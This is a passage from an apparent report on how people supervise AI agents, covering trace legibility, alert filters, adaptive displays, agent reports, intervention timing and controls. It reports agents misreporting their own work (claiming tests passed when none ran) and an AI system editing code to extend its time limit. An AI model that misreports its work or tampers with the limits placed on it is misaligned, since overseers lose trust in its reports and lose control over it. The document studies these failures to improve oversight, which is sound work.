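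Other evidence makes length a plausible cause. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw traces of DeepSeek's R1 model as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding of several kinds of trace. Summaries of the same traces were easier to follow. The raw traces were still the best for training other models, so text that helps a model can be hard for a person to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that the model's reasoning was long and repetitive, had no summary, and included self-corrections and jumps between steps. To find errors, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

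Designers might hope to solve this by giving the reasoning more structure. Lim and colleagues compared six formats with 50 participants, using short traces of about four steps. They planted a single error in some traces and asked participants to find it. Four of the formats show the pattern:

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
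| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of sub-problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by its solution, was among the worst for finding errors. As with the flowchart for web-browsing agents, the extra structure may lead people to focus more on whether the plan makes sense and less on the details.

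The differences in false alarms are weak evidence, though. Each participant judged one trace per format, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five mistakes. The planted errors also differed between formats, because the researchers put errors in factual questions into only two of them. The difference in locating errors is larger, but it comes from traces short enough to read in a minute. Plain steps might lose their advantage in a trace with hundreds of steps.

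People who fail to notice an error in the reasoning usually don't feel that they have missed anything. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who trusted and agreed with a model more were less likely to detect flaws in its reasoning. The correlation could reflect causation in either direction, since people who detect a flaw have good reason to trust the model less. Either way, a supervisor's trust in an agent is poor evidence that she has examined its reasons.

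People who use agents every day describe the same difficulty. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 of them at a large technology company. Ten often watched an agent while it worked, to catch mistakes and wrong assumptions. They mostly found the traces illegible, and one participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." Watching occasionally helped, as when one participant saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it.

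Pu and colleagues then built a side panel with a second AI assistant that reads the agent's trace and picks out decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user, such as who can edit a web page it is building. Sixteen people tried the panel while they made web applications and videos. They spent 13% of their waiting time on unrelated activities, compared with 35% without the panel, and noticed gaps in their own instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work.

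Their workload also rose, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about the agent's current step were the most useful, while those about actions several steps ahead took more effort to understand.

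## Whether software should choose what the supervisor sees

People using the side panel that Pu and colleagues tested don't have to read an agent's trace, but they see only the decisions that the second assistant picks out. If the assistant leaves out a decision, they will probably miss it. Every high-level or adaptive display carries this risk, because software chooses what to show. The attention this saves has to be weighed against the harm that supervisors miss as a result.

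### What a filter shows and hides

Suppose the mail-order firm's agents produce 1,000 events an hour, such as payments and address changes, and 10 of these are harmful. One filter catches 90% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. A stricter filter catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Per hour | No filter | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events shown | 1,000 | about 59 | about 17 |
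| Harmful events shown | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Harmful events hidden | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Harmful share of events shown | 1% | 15% | 41% |
| Time available for each event | 3.6 seconds | 1 minute | 3.5 minutes |

The two filters distinguish harmful events from harmless ones about equally well, with a *d′* of about 2.9 each. They differ in how much evidence they require to flag an event, so they could be the same program at two settings.

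The better setting depends on how long the supervisor needs to judge an event. If she needs one minute, she can read nearly everything the looser filter shows and see about nine harmful events. If she needs two minutes, she can read only 30 of the 59 events, which include between four and five harmful ones on average, whereas with the stricter filter she could read all 17 and see seven. With these numbers, the stricter filter is better when judging an event takes more than about 80 seconds.

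That assumes she reads the events in random order. If the software ranks them by how suspicious they look, the 17 events that the stricter setting would show come first on the looser setting's list. She can read those and then continue for as long as she has time, so the choice of setting matters less.

Removing the filter would not help the supervisor, because the 60 events she could read in an hour would contain fewer than one harmful event on average. But these counts don't account for severity, and a filter that catches 90% of harmful events could still hide the worst one.

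### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

A filter's false alarms and misses affect the supervisor differently. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* uses Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is how people respond when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is how they act when it is silent. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. After checking 50 harmless events in an hour, the supervisor may start dismissing flags without reading them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses mainly reduce reliance. If she learns that a stolen parcel never triggered a flag, she will probably check the green rows more closely.

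The cry-wolf effect could cancel the looser filter's advantage. If false alarms led the supervisor to dismiss three of the nine harmful events that the looser filter shows her, she would stop six, whereas the stricter filter shows her seven.

She also learns about false alarms faster than about misses, because checking an alert shows whether it was false, while a miss may never come to light. Her compliance may therefore match the filter's real accuracy while her reliance stays too high. For the same reason, she might ask for a stricter filter and believe it works better, even though it hides three times as many harmful events.

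Flags can also lead people to agree with them. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 novices looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained one. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. The aid had two settings, both correct 83% of the time. At one setting it missed 11 of 50 mines and raised six false alarms in 50 empty images, while at the other it missed five and raised 12.

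Participants who did not know about the settings reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, probably for two reasons. Most of the aid's rectangles were right even at the second setting (45 of 57), compared with about one in seven flags from the looser filter at the refund desk. Participants also got no feedback on their decisions during these trials, so they had little chance to learn which rectangles were wrong.

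The aid did not make them more accurate either. Once they had some practice, they were right 84% of the time without it and 81% or 82% with it. With the setting that raised more false alarms, they were significantly worse at telling mines from empty seabed than in their second session without the aid. Trained sonar operators might recognise more of the aid's mistakes.

### Highlighting some targets and missing others

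Software can also select without hiding anything, by marking the events it classifies as important. Everything else stays on the screen, but people may not look at it.

*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested this with eight soldiers and eight civilians. Each sat in a room whose walls displayed hilly terrain and searched it for tanks, soldiers and land mines. A simulated helmet display pointed an arrow towards every tank and half of the mines, then marked each of these targets once it came into view. In a tenth of the trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device close to a tank or a soldier. The display never marked the device, but the researchers had told participants to report it ahead of anything else and had made it stand out more from the background than the other targets.

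Participants found mines marked by the arrow much faster than unmarked ones and just as accurately. But they found the nuclear device 72% of the time when it was near an unmarked soldier and only 53% of the time when it was near a marked tank.

The design probably exaggerates this effect. Participants could report only one object per trial, so anyone who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it had no chance to find the device afterwards. Tanks and soldiers also look different, which may have affected the search. Even so, a supervisor with a long queue might behave similarly, dealing with the flagged refund and moving on before noticing the address change in the next row.

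Yeh and Wickens then varied how reliable the cues were, in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either always or 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. Improving a filter could therefore make supervisors less likely to notice the problems it doesn't mark, which would offset part of the benefit.

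*Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared cues on a helmet display with cues on a handheld one in two later experiments. When the display was otherwise sparse, people did better on marked targets with the helmet display, even if the cue was imprecise, but they did no better on unmarked ones. When the helmet display also contained information irrelevant to the task, the extra information made people detect targets less well than with the handheld display. The harm grew with the amount of data they had to inspect. These experiments also support the argument for filtering, because showing everything on top of the scene made targets harder to detect.

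Another danger is that the software may give a wrong cue. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people use cues in an augmented-reality headset to find one object among 48 in a room. For one group, the cues were wrong in 17% of trials. The type of cue that helped people most was also the one they followed most blindly when it was wrong.

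In all four studies, participants searched a scene for something visible. A supervisor with six rows of text has less to search, but she can't recognise a harmful refund at a glance, as she could a tank. The experiments give good reason to expect that enlarging one row will take her attention from the other five, but we can't estimate from them how many errors this would cause.

### Adaptation in unfamiliar situations

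An adaptive display chooses what to show based on patterns its designers expected or its software learned, so it should work best in routine situations. *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces* (Lavie and Meyer, 2010) found this in two driving-simulator experiments. Participants drove while using an in-car information system at one of four levels, from fully manual to fully adaptive. The researchers measured how long each task took and how much the car wandered in its lane.

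Full adaptation helped all drivers in familiar situations, particularly older drivers. When a situation was unfamiliar and the system had not adjusted to it, drivers' workload rose substantially and they performed worse. Intermediate levels of adaptation kept drivers involved and improved their skill at both kinds of task, but could also cause problems in unfamiliar situations.

The averages from such an experiment depend on how many unfamiliar situations the researchers include. At the refund desk, these might be one case in a hundred, and an adaptive display could save time overall while making that case harder. The display would then be a poor choice if the firm employs a supervisor mainly for cases its software can't handle. However, a wandering car and a slow response on an information system are very different from a wrongly approved payment, and a supervisor who isn't also driving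 can give more attention to an unfamiliar screen.

### What agents leave out of their reports

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report, which also filters what the supervisor sees because it mentions some actions and omits others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' plans and closing reports with logs of their actions in 5,851 sessions in which software developers had AI agents work on their code. The surrounding software, rather than the agents, recorded the logs, which covered 355,942 actions such as reading a file or running a command.

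On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The figure is low mostly because reports were short: the median report made four claims, while the median session had 59 actions. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so even a faultless report with four claims could have covered only 7% of 59 actions.

The researchers also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the log. Here too, a short list scores low even if everything on it is correct. A list of four correct actions out of 59 would score about 0.13.

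A supervisor doesn't need to know about every file an agent opened, but she needs the report to mention a deletion that can't be undone. The researchers did not measure how often reports mentioned such actions. The length and detail of the reports also gave little warning of trouble. The share of actions omitted from the report was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

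To test whether the claims were true, a person checked 99 of them by hand against the log and found a supporting action for 36%. In one unsupported case, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run a test. In another, it claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such step. The 99 came from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so reports as a whole are probably more accurate than this. Some unsupported claims may also have been true.

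The plans may help explain how such claims arise. An agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, then skip the tests but report all three steps. All of its report would match the plan, but only two thirds would match the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtracted the second share from the first to see whether a report was closer to the plan or to what the agent did. Across 2,327 sessions, this difference tended to be larger when agents had departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

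Part of this correlation follows from the definition. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the entire plan. Anything in the report that matches the plan then also matches the log, so the difference can't be positive. But the definition doesn't guarantee the result in the sessions where agents departed furthest from their plans, where reports typically resembled the plan more than the log. So when a report matches the plan a supervisor approved, the match doesn't prove that the agent followed the plan.

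All of the sessions involved coding agents, and 83% involved a single product, Claude Code. Agents that issue refunds may write different reports.

### When the agent and its summary fail together

An ordinary filter can miss a bad refund for reasons unrelated to why the agent made it. When the agent writes the summary, the same fault can cause both the bad refund and the summary's failure to reveal it, as with the store credit that the agent never looked up. The summary is then least reliable in the cases where the supervisor needs it.

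Summaries can be accurate overall and still misreport many of the failures. Suppose agents complete 1,000 tasks and get 20 wrong. If their summaries describe the 980 correct tasks accurately but describe half of the wrong ones as successes, they are accurate 99% of the time, yet someone who relies on them will miss half the errors. To find out whether summaries are safe to rely on, a firm should check them on tasks it knows went wrong.

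An adaptive display that enlarges a row only when the agent reports a problem or low confidence can fail in the same way.

### A separate summariser

The obvious remedy is to have different software write the summary or choose the events. Suppose the firm adds a second filter as good as the looser one and shows the supervisor everything that either of them flags. If their errors are independent, one harmful event in 100 gets past both, or about one every ten hours instead of one an hour. She would have to read about 106 events an hour instead of 59. If both filters miss the same harmful events, adding the second doesn't reduce the number missed.

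Using a second model doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge the same 99 claims that a person had checked, and it found support for 67% of them, compared with the person's 36%. It accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only seven that the person accepted. The judge came from the same model family as most of the agents, which the researchers list as a limitation because models can favour text from their own family. They did not test a judge from another family, so the leniency may have had a different cause.

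A model from another company would also miss the store credit if it read only the agent's trace, so the second summariser needs independent evidence too. For coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that the interface mark any claimed result, such as "all tests pass", if the log contains no action that could have verified it. Software could apply that rule without relying on the agent's honesty or memory, but the rule would not show whether the tests were any good.

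### Random samples of what the filter hid

The firm can also show the supervisor a random sample of the events that the filter did not flag. Reading 20 of these an hour would add about a third to her workload under the looser filter. It would rarely stop any harm, because only about one unflagged event in 940 is harmful. In a 40-hour week she would read 800 of them and find, on average, fewer than one that was harmful.

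The sample is more useful as a check on the filter. If the filter deteriorated and caught only half of the harmful events, she would find about four a week in the sample. The firm could investigate whenever she found three or more. With a working filter, she would find that many by chance in about one week in 18. With the deteriorated filter, she would find that many in about four weeks out of five. If the filter failed on a Monday, a week of damage could still occur before anyone noticed. The calculation assumes that she recognises a harmful event when she reads it, so she would need to open the account rather than the agent's summary of it.

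Sampling corrects the imbalance in what she learns about the filter's errors. Without it, nearly all her experience is of false alarms.

### Fixed positions on the screen

When an adaptive display moves an item, the supervisor has to look for it. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* explains that moving an item from where people expect it makes them search longer until they learn its new place, and that the disruption is greater the stronger their expectation and the farther the item moves. A supervisor who has worked with the same six rows for months has strong expectations about where each one is.

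However, a fixed display isn't necessarily best. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, found that people were much more satisfied with an adaptive interface when it was more predictable and when it was more accurate. Greater accuracy also made them perform better and use the adaptive part more. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, found that two ways of adapting lists had different benefits and drawbacks, depending on how accurate the software's suggestions were.

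A compromise is to keep the six agents in the same order and reserve one part of the screen for the software's selections. The supervisor would then know where to find each agent during an outage, when the software's choices are least likely to be right. Fixed positions make an omission easier to notice only if she knows what should be there. For example, she might ask about store credit if its space were empty, but she wouldn't if the row had never had a space for it.

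### Telling the supervisor what the software hid

A notice such as "941 events hidden, including 212 address changes" reminds the supervisor that the screen is incomplete. The firm could add an estimate, based on its random samples, of how many hidden events are harmful, for instance about one. She wouldn't know which one, but if she heard about a theft, she might open the address changes.

The evidence that such notices help people catch errors is weak. Knocton and colleagues told half of their participants how often to expect false alarms at each setting. These participants trusted the aid more, and their readiness to report a mine no longer changed significantly with the setting, but they were not significantly better at detecting mines. The instructions, as printed in the paper, also reverse which setting finds more mines, which may have made the information less useful.

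Explaining an adaptive system can have side effects too. *Usability Trade-offs for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Paymans, Lindenberg and Neerincx, 2004) tested the effect of helping people understand a mobile device that adapted to its surroundings. The help made the device easier to use but, unexpectedly, harder to learn. The paper concludes that designers can make such a system easier to use without improving people's understanding of it. A supervisor could likewise find her screen easy to use without being able to predict what it will hide.

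### Letting the supervisor set the filter

A supervisor who controls the filter can use the looser setting on a quiet morning and the stricter one during a sale, but people don't always adjust software well. Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) suggest combining user control with automatic adaptation where people don't customise the software effectively on their own.

The combination doesn't fix the supervisor's incentives. If she can tighten the filter to reduce her workload and never sees what it hides, she will probably tighten it too much.

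The firm can limit this by always showing certain actions, whatever the setting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of the coding agents' actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, 1,000 events an hour would include about three such actions, and the supervisor could check them all. Refund agents probably take irreversible actions much more often, so their firm would need a narrower rule, perhaps covering only payments above 200 euros and parcels sent to a new address.

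## Whether supervisors can intervene in time

A supervisor who sees every payment above 200 euros and every parcel going to a new address still has to act before the money or the parcel has gone. A display affects how quickly she can act, but the time she has depends mostly on the agent and on which of its steps the firm can still reverse.

### Five steps and a deadline

To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that something is happening, understand what is wrong, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked. Suppose an AI agent at the refund desk has just changed a customer's delivery address to a stranger's. In 20 seconds it will release the parcel to a courier, and after that the firm can't get it back. The times in this table are illustrative.

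| Step | High-level display | Drill-down display | Adaptive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | 4 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Understand that the address is wrong | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Decide | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Act | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Time until the agent stops | 42 | 35 | 18 |
| Confirm that it stopped | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the high-level display, one of six rows turns amber, which is easy to notice. But the row reads only "address changed", so the supervisor has to look up the customer in another program. The drill-down display lets her open the account with one click, but nothing draws her attention to it. The adaptive display enlarges the row and shows the old and new addresses side by side if its designers wrote a rule for this case. Without one, she might not notice the change.

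The supervisor meets the deadline only with the adaptive display, and then by just two seconds. If the stop command failed, she would find out after 23 seconds, when the parcel had already gone. If two such changes happened at once, she would stop the second one after 36 seconds.

The supervisor can gain time by pausing the agent before she investigates. If she takes two seconds to decide on a pause after noticing the change, the agent stops after 9 seconds with the high-level display, 17 with the drill-down display and 7 with the adaptive one. She can then investigate for as long as she needs.

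A pause also requires less evidence than a final decision. Suppose a stolen parcel costs the firm 100 euros, a pause costs 2 euros in delay, and cancelling a genuine address change costs 20 euros. If the supervisor always reaches the right answer after a pause, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of theft, *p*, is above 2%. Cancelling without investigating is better than doing nothing only when *p* is above about 17%, where *p* × 100 exceeds (1 − *p*) × 20.

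The firm could also have its software hold the parcel until she decides, which would make all three displays fast enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification rather than control when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action.

### Where interventions break down

The table assumes that she completes every step, but many people in the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* did not. The 36 participants used an AI agent to write short Python programs. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, such as ignoring refunds in a billing program.

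Participants completed 71 of these tasks and went beyond the compulsory checks in 65. In 40, they examined something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed it in two more tasks by other routes, for a total of 28 of 71 (39%).

Most failures therefore happened before participants had any useful evidence. In five cases they had the evidence but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it. Participants rarely knew that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five.

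Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, but an agent that acts every few seconds could still do a lot of harm while someone did this kind of check.

When the automatic checks failed visibly, the programmers readily identified the fault, but seeing the failure may have affected their later work only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The figure of one in 11 is weak evidence because it comes from six people. It also differs from the result of the Berlin experiment, in which students who had seen the aid fail kept checking carefully through 20 correct diagnoses. Those students knew which readings to open each time, whereas the programmers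 had to devise a new test for each task.

### Resuming control

People who have only been watching a system take longer to understand a problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people whose navigation task was automated by an expert system. After the system failed, poorer situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control people had kept while the system worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

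A louder alarm would not remove this delay, which arises after the person has noticed the failure. The result fits the later meta-analysis in which people performed worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. AI agents differ in that they usually keep going when they go wrong instead of stopping. But a supervisor who takes over halfway through a forty-step task also has to find out what has already happened. A display could make this faster by listing what the agent has finished, what it has left half done and what can't be reversed.

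Kahn and colleagues describe a fatal case in which pilots had to take over from an autopilot. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and it crashed into the Atlantic. A computer was announcing the stall, but there were so many alerts that the pilots had great difficulty recognising what was happening. Later analysts also worried that automation had left pilots with too little practice at flying by hand. A better display might have helped the crew with the alerts but could not have made up for a lack of practice.

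### Seeing an obstacle without acting

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers at the carmaker Volvo. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

The automated car reminded drivers to supervise it, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%.

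These drivers had completed the first step, but Victor and colleagues conclude that they did not understand that they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the object. Some may have thought a garbage bag was harmless, or assumed that nobody would let them crash on a test track, so the rate on a public road could be different. The experiment still reveals a serious problem for any system that judges supervisors by where they look, because such a system would have classed the drivers who crashed as attentive.

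Victor and colleagues recommend that designers either build automation that doesn't depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part. At the refund desk, a row that reads "possible duplicate" lets the supervisor assume the agent will look into it. A better row would read "possible duplicate; agent will pay in 15 seconds unless you stop it".

A follow-up study, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), examined the complete drives of 54 of the participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. It aimed to develop an algorithm to predict who would crash. Such an algorithm, like the models that predict when users of a web agent will step in, could give a warning before the emergency, while the person still has time to respond.

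### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 had little time and wrong information. Patriot's software can classify each object on its radar as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. Cummings and colleagues report that crews in automatic mode had about 15 seconds to veto a launch. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a person orders the launch.

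Kahn and colleagues report that the Patriot system misclassified two coalition aircraft that year, and three people died. In a third friendly-fire incident, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. In some of the year's incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, where it waited for approval, and a person confirmed the launch against a wrongly identified target. The short veto period is therefore only part of the explanation.

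A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures and criticised the displays, the software and the procedures for using them. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, and described the time for decisions about ballistic missiles as very limited. Training relied on rote drills rather than judgement, and crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. This was reasonable preparation for an incoming missile, but dangerous when a friendly aircraft looked like a threat.

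The American navy gives its crews more of the decisions on Aegis, a system with similar automation, but this has also failed. In 1988, while the warship *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian airliner. The crew had full authority, but under extreme stress they misunderstood what they saw, reported a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

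### Approving plans and correcting actions

If people are poor at stopping a bad action once it has begun, they may do better by preventing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants oversee agents on live websites using four strategies that differed in how they divided work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved.

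Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much. In general, the choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people faced than how well they corrected them. No strategy was best on all of the participants' ratings.

The number of harmful actions that get through is the number that occur multiplied by the share that supervisors fail to stop. Suppose agents take 30 harmful actions in 100 tasks and supervisors stop 40% of them. Then 18 get through. If planning halves the number of harmful actions and supervisors still stop 40%, nine get through. To match this without planning, supervisors would have to stop 70%.

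Planning may have made people better at correcting actions even if their success rate stayed flat. If it removed the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to catch, which could have hidden any improvement. The comments that Chen and colleagues collected also suggest that whether participants intervened depended both on the controls they had and on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement.

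People who supervise agents at work already do some of their supervision in advance. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's five tasks (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning) to argue that effective supervision shifts towards planning and teaching before a run and learning after it. The results from Chen and colleagues support the argument for planning, but a plan to "refund the lamp" would not have revealed the forgotten store credit.

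### Overseeing an agent on manipulative web pages

Some websites use dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 shopping, video and social-media sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight. They oversaw the agent by watching recordings they could pause, and they approved its actions by letting the recording continue or rejected them by skipping the task.

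Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent, but the published rates show this in only ten. In two tasks, people fell for the trick more often when they oversaw the agent, and in the other four everyone avoided it under both conditions.

Part of this success is due to Operator itself, which the researchers had chosen as the best of six agents. In tests without human oversight, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. The table averages the published rates for these two groups of tasks.

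| What Operator did without oversight | People alone avoided the trick | People overseeing Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trick (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

The second group is a better test of oversight because in the first, people could do well just by letting the agent continue. In the second group, people did better than they did alone, but they still failed nearly half the time, and this agent would hand them the decision in those cases. Only about 11 people did each task under each condition, so the individual rates are imprecise.

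The improvement came largely from participants' caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping avoided the trick even if they had not spotted it, but left the task unfinished. At a refund desk, a supervisor who stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected would delay many valid refunds.

People also noticed less of the page when they oversaw an agent. They reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

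The screen showed the agent's plan in text on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and often missed actions because the page changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues suggest marking the agent's reasons and the risky elements on the web page itself so that people would not have to switch, but they did not test that design. Because participants watched recordings, the study provides more evidence about noticing and deciding than about whether people could have corrected a live agent in time.

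### The controls a display needs

A supervisor who has decided to act needs a control that does what she intends. Five are especially useful:

- Pause holds the agent where it is and lets it resume later. It suits the moment when she suspects a problem but hasn't yet understood it.
- Stop ends the run. If the agent has cancelled an order but not yet created the replacement, stopping it leaves the customer with nothing, so the software has to finish or reverse the half-done step.
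- Undo reverses an action. It works for a changed address but not for a parcel that has left. For actions without an undo, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning repair, compensation or containment in advance.
- Take over lets her do the next steps herself and then hand the task back.
- Edit the plan changes what the agent will do next, for example by adding "check store credit" before the payment.

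Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that interventions should be temporary. The system returns to normal after a set time or event and shows the user that it has, so she can't forget to switch it back. At the refund desk, a supervisor might lower the limit for automatic refunds to 20 euros for one hour after a suspicious case. Herrmann also asks for an interface that suggests possible interventions and lets people start, end and revise them quickly. Suggestions could shorten the decision step, but they are also recommendations, so supervisors may follow a bad one.

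When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt the agent at any point. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reply that a pause button is useful only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. They describe four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. In their view, builders concentrate on timely intervention and neglect the other three.

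The Boeing 737 Max shows what can happen when supervisors don't know enough about the system they oversee. Pilots could override its new stabilising software, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well, according to Kahn and colleagues. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

The controls also have to work without the agent's cooperation. Passi and Singh recount a 2024 test of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A supervisor can't rely on a pause or a spending limit if the agent can change the software that enforces it.

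For the same reason, the payment provider or the courier, rather than the agent, should confirm that an action worked. The agent's own confirmation could mislead the supervisor, as the valve light misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

### How often to ask for approval

A firm could give supervisors time to intervene by making agents ask before every step, but supervisors might then start approving requests by reflex, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls approval fatigue. Reading the agent's reasons with each request adds work, and several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped them because they took too much time or attention. One said that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

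For mistakes that the agent can redo, the best interval between checks depends on three quantities. Let *k* be the time a check takes, *s* the time the agent needs for each step and *q* the chance that a step goes wrong. If every check finds any mistake and the agent then repeats its work from that point, the time lost is lowest with a check about every

√(2*k* / (*q* × *s*)) steps.

Suppose each check and each step takes half a minute, and each step has a 2% chance of error. In a forty-step task, asking the supervisor to check every ten steps would take about four minutes in checks and repeated work, compared with about 20 minutes for asking after every step and about seven for asking only at the end.

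The formula doesn't apply to irreversible steps, which need a check immediately beforehand, however recent the last check was. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists misplaced review as a separate risk, in which a person reviews the wrong step and the consequential one goes ahead unreviewed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* proposes assigning an explicit form of oversight, not necessarily the same one, to each kind of action, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

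The agent can keep working while the supervisor decides. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that software hold only the actions that depend on the disputed one. The agent could then answer the lamp customer's question about another order while the refund waits. Delays would do less harm, so the supervisor would be under less pressure to approve quickly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping the agent's actions by goal and letting the supervisor intervene when the task changes, instead of asking her to approve each action. She would then make one decision about "agent now refunds to a different card" instead of approving four separate steps. Someone would still have to choose which changes to show her, and could leave some out, as with any other filter.

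### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The table lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and how a display can help.

| Requirement | What a display can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Show what the agent checked and flag unusual actions | Show records that the firm never connected to it |
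| Remain aware of automation bias | Remind people, and report which planted errors they missed | Guarantee that they check |
| Interpret the output correctly | Put independent evidence beside the output | Supply the expertise to judge it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Provide the controls and show how long each will still work | Bring back a parcel or grant authority |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Provide a stop control and confirm its effect | Make a half-finished task safe by itself |

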